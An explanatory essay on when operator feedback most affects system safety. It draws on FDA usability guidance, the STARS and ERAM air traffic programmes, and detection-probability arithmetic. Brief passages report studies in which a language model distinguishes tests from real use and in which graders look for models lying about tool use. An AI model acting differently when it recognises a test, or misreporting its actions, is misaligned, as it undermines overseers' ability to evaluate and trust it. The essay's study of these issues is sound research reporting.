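# When in Development Operator Feedback Most Changes the Safety of AI Systems

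## What operator feedback is and when it can arrive

Operator feedback is what developers learn about a system from its operators, the people who use it in work or daily life. An operator might be an air traffic controller at a radar display, a nurse setting an infusion pump (a machine that feeds a drug into the body at a chosen rate) or someone typing questions to a chatbot. Engineers often say "end user" instead. A business that builds a product on an AI model is a deployer, and the people who use the product are the operators. Their feedback matters for safety because they sometimes run into dangers that nobody on the development team had thought of. How useful such a discovery is depends a good deal on when it comes.

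A hazard is a condition of the system, or of its use, that can lead to harm, such as a frayed cable or a display that people misread in dim light. A use error is an action or omission by the operator that leads to a result neither the operator nor the maker intended, often because of the design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) narrows the term for manufacturers to cases where device failure alone does not account for the result and where harm occurred or was possible. Reckless use and sabotage do not count. In one of the guidance's invented examples, American users enter a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. The device did not indicate which unit to use, so the remedy is to make the unit easier to notice.

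### When operators can try a system

The earliest operator feedback comes from iterative prototyping, in which operators try an unfinished version, developers change the design, and the cycle repeats. The version may be a crude mock-up, a simulation or a nearly complete prototype. Device makers call such a trial a formative test, meaning a test with users during design to find problems and guide changes. Almost anything can still change at this stage, which matters because some remedies are stronger than others. FDA ranks designing the hazard out as the best remedy (for example, using a connector that physically cannot fit the wrong port), followed by guards and alerts. Warnings and training rank last because people forget training and mislay manuals. Designing the hazard out also becomes expensive sooner than the other remedies. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997),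 a study of air traffic control, describes developers who let controllers try simulated versions of new tools while major changes were still cheap.

Early involvement also has drawbacks. Operators ask for more as they see more of the system, a problem project managers call "requirements creep". They may also prefer whatever resembles the equipment they already have. *Is There A Role For A "Test Controller"*, Westrum's 1994 paper on American air traffic equipment, reports this worry and another, that the operators on a design team may stop being operators. Several teams working on new controller consoles ended up with mostly supervisors, and one had eleven supervisors and a single controller. According to the accounts Westrum collected, supervisors lose their skill at controlling traffic quite fast.

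Late-stage acceptance testing checks the finished system against agreed criteria just before the customer or regulator accepts it. The equivalent for medical devices is the validation test, or summative test, in which users try the final design to show that it is safe to use. The participants must resemble the real users and perform every task on which a mistake could cause serious harm. Westrum describes controllers at this stage as intelligent customers, who look for remaining bugs after the overall design is fixed. A test this late can still stop a release, but it is much less able to change the design, because any large change requires more design work and another test. FDA observes that if a validation test reveals design flaws and no formative testing came before it, it has in effect become a costly formative test. A manufacturer may not resolve the problem by promising to fix it in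 the next version.

Staged deployment releases the system to a few sites or users and then to more, as developers find and fix problems. It is continuous when updates keep arriving after full release. Operators now use the real system in real work for the first time. How much can change depends on the technology and the institution around it. At American air traffic facilities in the early 1990s, formal approval of a local software correction took about a year, so staff quietly tested corrections at two in the morning while controlling aircraft by other means. It also matters whether users have a fallback, a working older system or version they can return to when the new one fails.

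These stages are simplified, and real projects run several kinds of test in a row. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, listed developmental tests, operational tests, acceptance tests and field shakedowns. AI companies have their own sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes moving from research to internal deployment to external deployment, which makes the company's own staff the first operators. The economics are much the same everywhere. Westrum reports a remark by Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation, that a problem has to be paid for only once if it is fixed during research and development, but every day if it is left in place.

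### Behaviour, reports and ratings

Operator feedback takes three forms, which can give conflicting evidence about the same system. The first is observation of what operators do, either directly or through logs. The second is problems that operators report in interviews, complaints or incident forms. The third is ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up, which a developer totals across many users.

Observation catches errors that the operator never noticed. The FDA warns that a test participant may make several use errors and afterwards have no complaints. More often, a participant makes no serious error but points out something confusing that could have caused one. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks for both observation and interviews, and does not accept interviews as a substitute for observation. In another of the guidance's invented cases, three participants start flushing an infusion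 line before disconnecting it from the patient. Observers see the error but cannot explain it until the interviews, when all three say that the on-screen options confused them. Two other participants, who had not made the error, describe the same confusion.

Language models allow observation at a scale that no usability laboratory could reach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, using automated graders to look for misbehaviour such as lying about the use of a tool. The graders judged the model's conduct, but the operators supplied the situations in which it occurred.

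Ratings are easy to collect from anyone willing to click. They record whether people liked a result, not whether it was safe, and people can't mark down a danger they didn't notice. Averaging also hides rare events. If 9,999 people give a system five stars and one person gives it one star because of a dangerous fault, the average is still 4.9996.

### Why operators know things that developers do not

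The most careful account of this is *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995), a study of two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own plants. One machine inspected solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. After installation, users ran into 27 problems serious enough to deserve repair, 22 of which surprised both users and developers.

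One surprise was that the placing machine's camera, which it used to find its position on each board, sometimes failed on the factory's light yellow boards. The machine had worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, but those samples happened to be green. The factory staff had always known that boards varied in colour. They never mentioned it because they had no idea the developers would care, and the developers did not think to ask.

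Von Hippel and Tyre give a good reason to doubt that interviewing the staff better would have revealed the problem. A circuit board has a weight, a thickness, a flexibility, a chemical composition and many other properties, and colour began to matter only once the engineers had chosen a particular camera and lighting. Nobody could have identified the relevant fact beforehand without going through a huge number of irrelevant ones. It emerged when the machine failed in the factory, whereas a prototype tested on green boards would have passed. This suggests that operators' knowledge becomes useful mainly when they have something to try under conditions close to their own.

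For 15 of the 22 surprises, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed during design. The designers lacked it in five of those cases, and in the other ten they had it but did not see what it implied. For example, they knew that components would land on mounds of solder paste, but in the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead of paste to avoid the rules on hazardous materials, so they never saw components slide off the mounds.

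The remaining seven problems arose from changes after installation, so no earlier test could have shown them. Five came from the users' experience with the machines. Operators of the placing machine, for instance, had to correct component positions far more often than anyone had expected, and rather than retype coordinates they used an obscure command several menus down. The designers learned from that workaround what the machine lacked. The other two problems came from work elsewhere in the process. Engineers there thinned the plastic film on the boards for unrelated reasons, and the inspection machine's laser began to read the layers underneath. The sample is small, comes from one company, and includes only problems that somebody had diagnosed. Still, the timing is suggestive, since most mismatches that existed from the start showed up within a month of installation, while those that came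 from users' learning appeared later.

Hospitals and control rooms present difficulties that a quiet test room doesn't. Alarms sound over other noise, several models of the same device may share a room, and users get interrupted. In one FDA example, a user breaks off while entering patient data, comes back, and never realises that some fields are still blank. Sites also differ. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings offer different clues to the same problem and different means of solving it. In air traffic control, Detroit's airport needed 190 local corrections to one release of the FAA's software. Westrum also repeats a rumour that IBM, with Seattle as its test site, removed phone jacks that a second controller relied on at busier centres, and restored them after Cleveland and others protested. If the story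 is true, relying on feedback from Seattle alone made the design worse for busier centres.

Tests can also alter the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People may be more careful in a test than on a night shift, and a language model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

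### The chance of seeing a hazard

However realistic a trial is, it may be too small. Suppose a hazard shows itself to any one user with probability *p*. The chance that a user misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* users all miss it, if their experiences are independent, is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the hazard appears at least once, is whatever remains:

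1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

FDA's general minimum for a test is 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a hazard affects 1 user in 10, a test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9^15). Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 participants.

Fifteen sessions would reveal a hazard that appears in 1 session in 10,000 only about 0.15% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it takes roughly 30,000 sessions, in which it will occur three times on average. That average is about the same for any rare hazard, because 95% detection takes about 3/*p* sessions, where *p* is the probability of the hazard per session. These events provide data in a laboratory, but in live use each one may injure someone. A developer who recognises the first and acts on it at once may avoid the rest.

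The formula overstates the chance that most real tests will reveal a problem. It assumes that *p* is known, fixed and the same for everyone, which FDA says does not hold in the real world, where skill, experience and surroundings all affect the probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that gives each query to a model its own probability: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If 1 user in 10 always triggers a hazard and the other nine never do, 15 testers with a hundred sessions each are no more likely to reveal it than 15 testers with one session each. If the recruiter happens to choose only users who never trigger it, no number of sessions will reveal it.

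A typical evaluation of a language model contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula, a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Reviewers also have to recognise the failure. When Williams and colleagues planned a search of about 700,000 samples of real use, they assumed that reviewers would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten occurrences. On that assumption, and with an allowance for several new kinds at once, the search could rule out only behaviours that occur in more than about 0.003% of samples. A rate of roughly 0.0004% would have been enough for a single sighting.

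Developers can partly avoid the wait. Jones and colleagues gave a model the same query many times, which reveals a small chance of a bad answer that a single try could miss, and then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones people will send, and operators decide what those will be.

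### What it means to change safety most

Feedback changes safety most when it exposes a hazard, somebody acts on the finding, and little harm happens before the fix. Prototyping limits the harm and gives developers the most freedom to change the design, but it involves few users in artificial conditions. Deployment involves many users in real conditions, but the system may injure them. An acceptance test can catch hazards that prototyping missed before the public is exposed to them, if the testers and conditions are realistic enough and the customer is willing to refuse the system.

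The same four questions apply to every case, whether it involves a radar display or a chatbot: what hazard the operators exposed, why the developers had missed it, whether the design could still change, and whether anyone acted on the feedback.

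## STARS: air traffic displays that controllers tested late in development

The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) shows American controllers the aircraft around an airport. The FAA ordered it in 1996 to replace the Automated Radar Terminal System (ARTS), which dated from the 1970s. Its users work in radar rooms and handle aircraft between about 5 and 50 nautical miles from the airport, according to *National Airspace System* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). STARS replaced the ARTS console's round single-colour screen, knobs and switches with a larger, square colour screen, menus, windows and a trackball.

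The FAA was in a hurry to replace this equipment. It had already tried to do so through a larger programme, the Advanced Automation System, but cancelled that part in 1994. In the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), Inspector General Kenneth Mead told Congress that engineers had estimated software development and testing would take 32 months, but the FAA had allowed 25. To save time, it bought a commercial product that Raytheon had developed for controllers in countries with different traffic and airspace. The contract covered 172 facilities for $940 million, and the first system was due to start operating in December 1998.

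A member of the controllers' union led the group that wrote the STARS requirements in 1994, and controllers and maintenance technicians helped choose Raytheon. After the FAA signed the contract in September 1996, their representatives could only advise. The FAA had acknowledged in its February 1995 human factors plan that the schedule "does not provide time for any human factors design development". Staff relied instead on paper prototypes, technical discussions and some demonstrations. The FAA planned an evaluation of the original design but never carried it out. Controllers from a range of facilities first reviewed the system in Raytheon's laboratory in the autumn of 1997, a year after the contract.

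The FAA was already using a better approach in another programme, a set of automated tools for controllers, which combined rapid prototyping with early field trials by working controllers (Harwood and Sanford, 1994). In 1994 the Mitre Corporation, which advises the FAA, reviewed the failed Advanced Automation System and recommended prototyping more and involving controllers at better times, partly to avoid costly redesigns.

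By September 1997 controllers were warning publicly that the new design might hinder their work, as Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997) reported. Congress held a hearing in October and wanted an independent assessment by 19 December. Formal acceptance testing was due to begin in January.

### Five days in December

The STARS Human Factors Team's *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System Human Factors Review* (1997) describes the assessment that human factors specialists ran from 8 to 12 December. Of the fourteen controllers who attended, twelve evaluated the system. They had on average 14 years' experience of this kind of work and about seven hours' experience of any version of STARS. They tried a prototype of the programme's first stage, which added the new screens to the old ARTS computers. The prototype's makers had already replaced the STARS keyboard, which was laid out like a personal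 computer's, with the alphabetical one that controllers knew, so the results don't include complaints about the unfamiliar layout.

The controllers spent Monday and Tuesday learning the system and the airspace around Boston. On Wednesday they directed simulated Boston traffic in three one-hour runs while working through a checklist of functions, with half the usual number of aircraft so that they had time to try everything. Thursday's three runs had heavier traffic and planned disturbances, including a runway change and, at the end of the last run, a switch to the backup system. Halfway through each run a fresh controller took over the position, because a handover makes people open functions they might otherwise not use. A third controller and a specialist watched. The group discussed what had gone wrong after every run and reviewed a combined list of the problems on Friday.

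The final list had 98 items in nine categories: data input, workspace, windows, aircraft symbols, aircraft data labels, display settings, memory and attention, menus, and system functions. The controllers gave the system an average rating of 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well it had supported their work.

### Three of the hazards

STARS put its menus and lists in opaque windows that covered parts of the radar picture and hid any aircraft beneath them. During the simulations, the windows also hid weather and handoffs, the signals controllers use to pass aircraft to one another. Controllers had pointed out before the test that a window could also cover a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft may come too close. Many controllers moved the windows to the edges of the screen. This uncovered the traffic, but it put the windows outside the area controllers habitually scan and made the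 trackball slower to use. Shrinking the status window to an icon freed more space but hid its alert messages.

On an ARTS console, a controller could brighten the picture by turning a knob without looking away from the aircraft. STARS used menus for the same adjustment, which took four keystrokes and the trackball, according to the Inspector General. The controller had to find the right menu and option, then check that the change had taken effect. Anyone who made a mistake partway through had to start again. In the simulations, controllers became so absorbed in the menu window that they missed handoffs.

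Running new screens on old computers created a less obvious hazard. The prototype accepted two sets of commands, one for ARTS and one for the new display, and the cursor's position determined which applied. Some controllers typed an ARTS command called Quick Look while the cursor was in the new display's window. The system interpreted this as a command to change the length of the lines that join aircraft to their labels, and gave no sign of an error. To avoid this, controllers had to keep track of the cursor while directing traffic, and it sometimes jumped by itself.

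### Reasons for doubt

The assessors acknowledged several limits to their work. Two days of training had not made anyone proficient, so some complaints may have reflected unfamiliarity. To save time, they had chosen controllers who already knew something of STARS, whereas a normal evaluation would have used a cross-section of people new to it. They did not compare STARS directly with ARTS or measure performance objectively. The items are therefore hazards that experienced people recognised, but there is no estimate of how often each would lead to an error.

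All the controllers in the test belonged to the union that had been pressing the complaints. Its representatives asked the team leader not to hand out a questionnaire about the training. The union then supplied a statement that the training had been "quite adequate" and that the problems could only come from the equipment, which is a much stronger conclusion than the assessors' own.

At a House hearing the following March, Congressman James Oberstar asked the union's president, Michael McNally, about the charge that controllers were rejecting modern technology in favour of familiar habits. McNally replied that such critics did not understand air traffic control and invited them to visit a facility (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *FAA's Modernization Programs*, 1998).

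Habit probably explains some items on the list. People who have used one console for 14 years will dislike many things about its successor, and controllers abroad were already using a version of the commercial product. The hidden aircraft and the misread command are harder to explain by habit. The human factors specialists, who had no ARTS habits, answered more favourably than the controllers but still judged most features negatively.

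Other limits of the test would have left problems off the list. The controllers rated the traffic as less complex than the traffic at their home facilities. The formula for detection probability gives twelve people about a 72% chance of revealing a problem that affects one controller in ten. The assessors thought they might have overlooked some issues.

### From a list to a redesign

The complaints got a response largely because they had reached Congress. McNally told the House hearing that a joint team had closed 87 of the 98 items by 25 February 1998. Mead was more cautious, saying that the team had identified potential solutions for about 87 but that nobody had yet worked out how they would affect the schedule. The technicians who would maintain STARS had raised another 106 issues. The controllers proposed bringing back much of the old console, including knobs, a recessed alphabetical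 keyboard and aircraft symbols comparable to those of ARTS. Mead wanted future programmes to avoid "11th hour retrofits", but he thought strong management could limit this delay to a few months.

Fixing the problems took years. The assessors had believed that standard engineering practices would deal with them, and the only early estimate for a fix, $1 million and two months to make the windows transparent, sounded manageable. Nobody seems to have allowed for the structure of the software. GAO explained in 2002 that the commercial product's display code was tightly coupled to the code that calculated aircraft positions, which made the display difficult to change. The FAA had Raytheon separate the two, and the purchase of finished software became a large development project.

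The new plan included the early trials that the first plan lacked. Aviation Today's *Putting STARS to Use* (2000) names El Paso and Syracuse as the evaluation sites, where the FAA tested the redesigned displays before combining them with new computers. The FAA commissioned the full system at Philadelphia in June 2003, four and a half years after the date originally set for the first site.

The late test was useful for safety because it revealed these 98 problems in a simulation, before any American controller had directed real aircraft with STARS. But the delay was also bad for safety, because controllers had to keep using ageing equipment. ARTS, the fallback, also needed repair, and the FAA spent around $90.5 million on interim replacements while it waited.

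### What the delay cost

The usual estimate of the damage is $500 million and three years. These figures appear in GAO's *FAA Needs to Ensure Better Coordination When Approving Air Traffic Control Systems* (2004), which compares five FAA systems, but they come from FAA officials. GAO attributes the damage in one place to leaving controllers and technicians out of the design phase and in another to compressing the schedule. The two causes are connected, since controllers and technicians were left out because the schedule was short. Both passages rely on the same estimate, which has no independent calculation behind it.

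Nor is $500 million the price of asking late. The original $940 million had allowed for only limited human factors work on a basic commercial product. Some of the extra money went on work that a properly planned programme would also have paid for, and some on new functions. To know what lateness cost, one would have to subtract the price of doing the same work early, and nobody has published that figure. (Whether late fixes generally cost more is a matter for studies of many projects.)

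STARS had other problems too. Raytheon missed a software deadline in September 1997, three months before the assessment, partly because it had been slow to hire engineers. By 2003 the programme office's cost estimate had grown to $1.69 billion, well beyond the cost of the original redesign. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs to Reevaluate STARS Costs and Consider Other Alternatives* (2003) criticised the programme office for weak control of the contract, including seven years without an independent audit of the main contractor's bills.

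### ASDE-X, where controllers took part throughout

GAO's counterexample is Airport Surface Detection Equipment – Model X (ASDE-X), which is meant to prevent runway collisions. It combines radar with other sensors to show tower controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground. The programme office involved controllers and technicians from the time it first worked out what the system should do, through requirements, design and testing, and they attended technical meetings with the engineers. GAO credits their involvement with requirements that were neither too demanding nor too loose.

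| | STARS | ASDE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the first plan | 172 | 25 |
| First cost estimate | $940 million | $424 million |
| Later estimate | $1.46 billion, for 50 sites | $510 million, with seven sites added |
| Planned start at first site | December 1998 | May 2003 |
| First site commissioned | June 2003 | October 2003 |

ASDE-X did even better than the table shows. Of the $86 million increase, about $81 million paid for the seven extra sites, and Congress added $5 million for Dulles Airport. The original work stayed on budget by these figures, although the first site opened five months late.

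The controllers do not account for all of this. ASDE-X was a smaller programme, and some participants attributed its sound requirements to its managers' strong technical expertise. STARS also had to replace the screen on which controllers did nearly all their work, so there were more habits and functions to get wrong. FAA programmes could also go badly wrong without any dispute over displays. The agency's satellite navigation system, WAAS, ran six years late and $1.5 billion over its first estimate, mainly because of an unrealistic schedule, poor coordination and a very hard technical requirement.

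The FAA also tried to hurry ASDE-X and awarded that contract before it had settled all the requirements, but the resulting problems were far smaller than those with STARS. This favours GAO's explanation, though two programmes can't show whether the controllers' involvement made the difference or whether capable managers are more likely to involve controllers. GAO was also measuring money and time, and didn't list hazards that controllers removed from ASDE-X, so the comparison is better evidence about cost and schedule than about safety.

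### What a requirements meeting could have caught

Nobody sorted the 98 items by how early they could have been found, but the descriptions allow a rough sorting. Controllers could have found some of them by reading a written list of planned functions. For example, they could have noticed that the prototype had no way to store a controller's preferred display settings or check the radar's alignment. They would also have raised the loss of the knobs if somebody had told them about it.

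Some items were software faults that engineers could have found on their own. For example, a bug made one audible alarm sound from the main computer instead of the workstation.

Many of the other problems appeared only when someone handled moving traffic on a working screen. STARS drew a trapezoid around each aircraft to show how uncertain its position was, which on paper sounds like an improvement on a simple radar blip. In motion, the trapezoid and the aircraft's label updated at different moments, so they seemed to drift apart and catch up. The trapezoid also rotated as the aircraft moved, which could make the aircraft look as if it was turning. Controllers feared that they might misjudge the distance between aircraft. The jumping cursor and the misread commands also appeared only in use. Like the trouble a factory's new camera had with yellow circuit boards, these problems hardly existed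 until there was a particular design to try.

"Windows that the user can move, resize or close" sounds harmless in a specification, but a still picture of an opaque window half covering an aircraft might have been enough to start the argument.

One of the controllers' 1994 requirements, which the contract included, was a shelf with room for two pads of paper. STARS had the shelf, but to use the space, controllers had to push the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position. The requirement didn't mention that they needed to write and type within the same few minutes. This isn't quite a fair test of what controllers can achieve in a meeting, because the FAA had deliberately kept the requirements general to give suppliers of existing products more latitude. Still, it suggests that a requirement can be correct and met without describing the work.

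The FAA could have had American controllers test a working screen with simulated American traffic before it signed a contract, rather than waiting until late 1997, because it had limited the competition to companies with air traffic systems already in operation. The December assessment took five days, plus some weeks of preparation. Who tests the screen matters as much as when they test it. Oberstar recalled an earlier demonstration for the Advanced Automation System in which an IBM employee explained that a controller could send a message to a cockpit with 57 keystrokes. The engineers managed this easily in their laboratory, where they had no aircraft to control.

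The December simulation also had gaps. Four controllers ran sectors that six would staff on a busy day at Boston, nobody tested two people sharing a screen, and the computers behind the displays were still the old ones. In August 2002, less than three months before it was due to handle live traffic at Philadelphia, the full system still had 73 unresolved software problems in the two most serious classes. The FAA had also dropped its plan to try STARS first at Memphis, a quieter site, because it had promised to have Philadelphia ready for the opening of a new terminal. ERAM, a later FAA system, passed acceptance and then failed at its first live sites.

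## ERAM: an air traffic system that passed acceptance and failed at its first live sites

En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) is the computer system that American controllers in 20 regional centres use to manage high-altitude traffic, typically above 10,000 feet. It processes radar data and flight plans, displays the results on controllers' screens and helps them hand each flight to the next controller on its route. Their old system, Host, dated back about 40 years, and in 2002 the FAA hired Lockheed Martin to replace it at every centre by the end of 2010, for $2.1 billion.

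Host, the system ERAM replaced, was hard to copy because staff had patched it over the years to suit local airspace, and most centres ran their own version. *ERAM Troubles* (James, 2012) quotes an FAA warning that the replacement might reproduce the well-documented functions and still miss the ways controllers had adapted Host to "make it do what they want". Controllers could have described some of these adaptations, but according to GAO they took no part in designing ERAM or in its first tests. However, FAA spokeswoman Laura Brown said in CBS News's *Controllers: FAA's Computers Have Problems* that several dozen controllers who were not union officials had joined the planning. The two accounts may both be right, since controllers could have helped plan ERAM's introduction without having a say in its design.

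### What acceptance required

Government acceptance is the point at which the FAA takes over responsibility for a system from its contractor. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) gives the fullest account of how ERAM reached it. Lockheed Martin had to complete the developmental tests in the contract, list every problem report, show that the system met all contractual requirements, and complete audits of its functions and physical make-up. As the auditors describe the criteria, the company did not have to fix every problem it listed. After acceptance, the FAA paid to fix any new problems. The FAA's purchasing rules gave no specific guidance on accepting large software systems, so each programme manager decided what acceptance meant.

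ERAM met its acceptance criteria in 2007 in tests with simulated aircraft at the FAA's Technical Center in Atlantic City. Test staff had tried the basic software but had not fully tested its links with radars, with other control systems or across several sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide among themselves. They had also tested the tracker, the software that turns radar reports into aircraft on the screen, too little. STARS used the same tracker, and the auditors had found similar faults in STARS, including labels that separated from their aircraft.

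The Technical Center could run only limited scenarios, and GAO found that none of them had revealed a fault that made hand-offs between controllers fail. A hand-off involves at least two sectors, and one between centres also involves two computer systems, so a test without those connections is unlikely to reveal such a fault. Acceptance also did not require controllers to handle real traffic on ERAM at a working centre.

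### Night runs and a fallback

The FAA chose Salt Lake City and Seattle as ERAM's first live sites. Controllers there began with runs of four to eight hours, usually late at night when few aircraft were flying. The FAA planned to follow these with 48-hour weekend runs, then longer periods that included weekdays, and finally continuous use. Until a centre reached continuous use, Host remained available as the fallback. The FAA also had a separate backup, Enhanced Backup Surveillance (EBUS), with its own hardware and software.

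At 11:30 on a Friday night in October 2009, staff at Salt Lake City switched to ERAM. The local union representative, Doug Pincock, said they meant to leave it on indefinitely, but they shut it down about nine hours later. KSL's *Computer glitch delays flights, raises safety concerns* reported that ERAM had labelled a Continental flight that had just taken off for Houston as a SkyWest flight from Omaha that had landed a few minutes earlier. A controller who needed to move the Continental aircraft out of another aircraft's way might have called the wrong flight. The controller on duty noticed the mistake at once, but controllers told CBS News that the workload was light and that a busier person might have missed it.

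Brown said there had been no safety problem because the error affected only one aircraft, and that the FAA ran tests to find such faults. The union answered that ERAM had misidentified aircraft at least twice in other recent tests. Brown also denied Pincock's claim that an FAA official in Washington had pressed managers to switch the system back on that same night and that they had refused.

Returning to Host caused some disruption. The FAA held aircraft on the ground for about 20 minutes, and Pincock counted 21 delayed departures at Salt Lake City. AVweb's *NATCA, FAA Spar Over NextGen Implementation Snags* reported that the backup caused serious problems, that controllers lost information about aircraft on their screens, and that all five neighbouring centres were affected. A fallback shortens a failure, but switching to it while aircraft are in the air is itself risky and needs its own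 tests.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the union, wanted the FAA to stop testing on live traffic until the two sides agreed how to work together. The FAA stopped in March 2010, with the union's support, after further runs produced more critical safety errors. By then, testing at the two sites had revealed more than 200 problems, as Inspector General Calvin Scovel told Congress in *Actions Needed To Meet FAA's Long-Term Goals for NextGen* (2011).

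Salt Lake City began using ERAM continuously in October 2010, and Seattle did in December. Both sites had critical failures before the end of the year, and Seattle went back to Host for several weeks.

### What live traffic exposed

ERAM repeatedly attached flight data to the wrong aircraft. The controller then had to retype the information, sometimes for several aircraft, which took attention away from keeping them apart and created new chances for error. Instructions to hand an aircraft to the next sector failed, or its flight data disappeared. In one case, which the DOT Office of Inspector General illustrates with a picture of the screen, two aircraft at different altitudes crossed safely on the display, and ERAM then drew a nonexistent third "ghost" aircraft and sounded a conflict alert.

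The system also stopped altogether at times. ERAM has two identical, linked channels, one backing up the other. In live use, both sometimes failed together, and sometimes one caused the other to fail. Each failure caused a brief loss of air traffic control.

In early 2011 a team from the FAA's own Office of Independent Safety Assessment judged ERAM "not operationally ready for national deployment". It identified 17 hazards that the FAA had to fix or reduce before adding sites. Later that year, programme officials and the union agreed on what counted as ERAM's core functions and on 117 issues to address before deployment resumed. (The 200 problems, 17 hazards and 117 issues are different kinds of list, so the numbers don't show whether ERAM was getting better or worse.)

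In November 2011 Salt Lake City had another critical failure and returned to the legacy backup for several hours. While testing an emergency repair, staff found a different critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year and could have caused failures at one or more of the centres about to start using ERAM. Salt Lake City and Seattle had each run the system continuously for about a year without anyone noticing the defect. Live use doesn't expose every defect, and some conditions may never arise at only two sites.

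By then, the FAA had delayed completion by 44 months, from December 2010 to August 2014, and added $330 million to the budget.

### Why the reports changed so little at first

Salt Lake City reached the site acceptance milestone in April 2008, eight months early but with more problem reports than expected. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA dismissed or ignored such warnings and concentrated on reaching milestones early. The FAA reported until December 2009 that the programme was on or ahead of schedule, although serious problems had turned up at the sites by June.

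The milestones were misleading. "Initial operating capability" meant only that a centre could control live traffic for short periods, but the FAA treated it as the turning point for wider deployment. In March 2011, the same month the independent assessors issued their final report, a routine progress report listed ERAM as having met every milestone on time or early. Nobody had added the extra software repairs to the plan used to measure progress, so they did not count as delays. As the work grew, the FAA also raised its cost targets, and it paid the contractor, Lockheed Martin, over $150 million in bonuses for meeting them.

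FAA officials and staff at the centres told the auditors that people routinely kept bad news about ERAM from senior management. Senior programme officials at headquarters had suppressed it. Staff at the sites felt pressure to keep to the schedule and doubted that the programme office would fix what they found. Some faults came back after engineers repaired them, which probably didn't encourage people to report more.

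The programme office had also failed to make clear to the first sites that the software was immature and that controllers would have to find its problems and judge the repairs. The controllers had expected something that looked and worked like Host. The auditors think this misunderstanding added to the unexpectedly high number of problem reports. Some of those reports may have described differences from Host and not faults. The misunderstanding probably also affected safety, because people have more reason to double-check a trial version than a finished one.

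The FAA declared ERAM ready for further deployment despite the assessors' verdict. New working groups of FAA and union representatives then called for a halt, and the agency cancelled plans to start at three more centres in April 2011. Controllers had been reporting faults for well over a year before they had a formal say in when deployment should continue.

### Controllers in the factory

The FAA replaced senior programme managers in 2011 and gave the union a role in running the programme. GAO describes an agreement to assign 16 controllers to the Technical Center, 12 of them from high-altitude centres, to test repairs alongside the contractor's engineers. A national team of controllers also helped design the repairs. Fran Hill, who directed the programme at Lockheed Martin, told James that the union now helped define changes early and tested every new release in the factory. Each release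 also went through a new round of tests at several sites, so faults that depended on local conditions had more chances to appear before general use.

In its reply to the auditors, the FAA cited as evidence of improvement that site tests of three successive versions in 2012 found 61, 42 and then 29 serious problems. The decline is encouraging, but three versions are few, and a version with fewer changes would also produce fewer problems. The DOT Office of Inspector General agreed that ERAM had improved and credited management attention, better control of risks and close work with controllers. These all changed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the work with controllers.

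By August 2013, 16 of the 20 centres were using ERAM at least part of the time. Controllers still complained that the schedule came first, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM, but Critical Work on Complex Sites* (2013). The programme office had reclassified some of the controllers' requirements as "enhancements" and postponed them to later versions. One was the ability to shift airspace to another controller when weather or traffic changed, which some centres needed to manage their traffic. Controllers had gained more influence over how engineers found and repaired faults than over which needs the programme funded.

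### The August 2015 outage

The FAA announced on 30 April 2015 that ERAM was operating at all 20 centres. On 15 August the Washington centre, in Leesburg, Virginia, lost the system for several hours. The cause was a new function that let each controller set up a window of frequently used data. When a controller deleted something from the window, ERAM failed to remove it from memory. The leftover data built up until it reached the storage limit and used up processing power that the rest of the system needed (AINonline, *Eram Software Function Caused Automation Lapse, FAA Says*, 2015).

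The controllers were using the window for its intended purpose. The FAA said that tests had not revealed the fault and that Lockheed Martin was looking into why. One likely reason is that the failure depended on the combined effect of many small adjustments. The usual formula for detection probability assumes that sessions are independent, but here the effects of each adjustment carried over to the next. A hundred short tests that each started with clear memory could all pass, while one long run with many controllers would fail.

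Using backup systems and procedures, controllers handled between 70% and 88% of the usual Saturday traffic at Washington's three main airports. FlightGlobal reported 492 delays and 476 cancellations. The function was optional, so this time the FAA was able to act quickly by switching it off while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

The agency also pointed out that ERAM had been available more than 99.99% of the time since its completion that year. Across 20 centres running day and night from the end of April, 0.01% of the operating time comes to about five hours. If the FAA averaged over all the centres, an outage could cancel hundreds of flights without bringing availability below 99.99%.

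Other failures had different causes. In 2014, data from a U-2 spy plane disrupted ERAM at the Los Angeles centre, and controllers had to telephone flight plans to neighbouring facilities, according to Wings Magazine's *Data from U-2 spy plane caused havoc in L.A*. The FAA then changed ERAM to require altitude details in flight plans.

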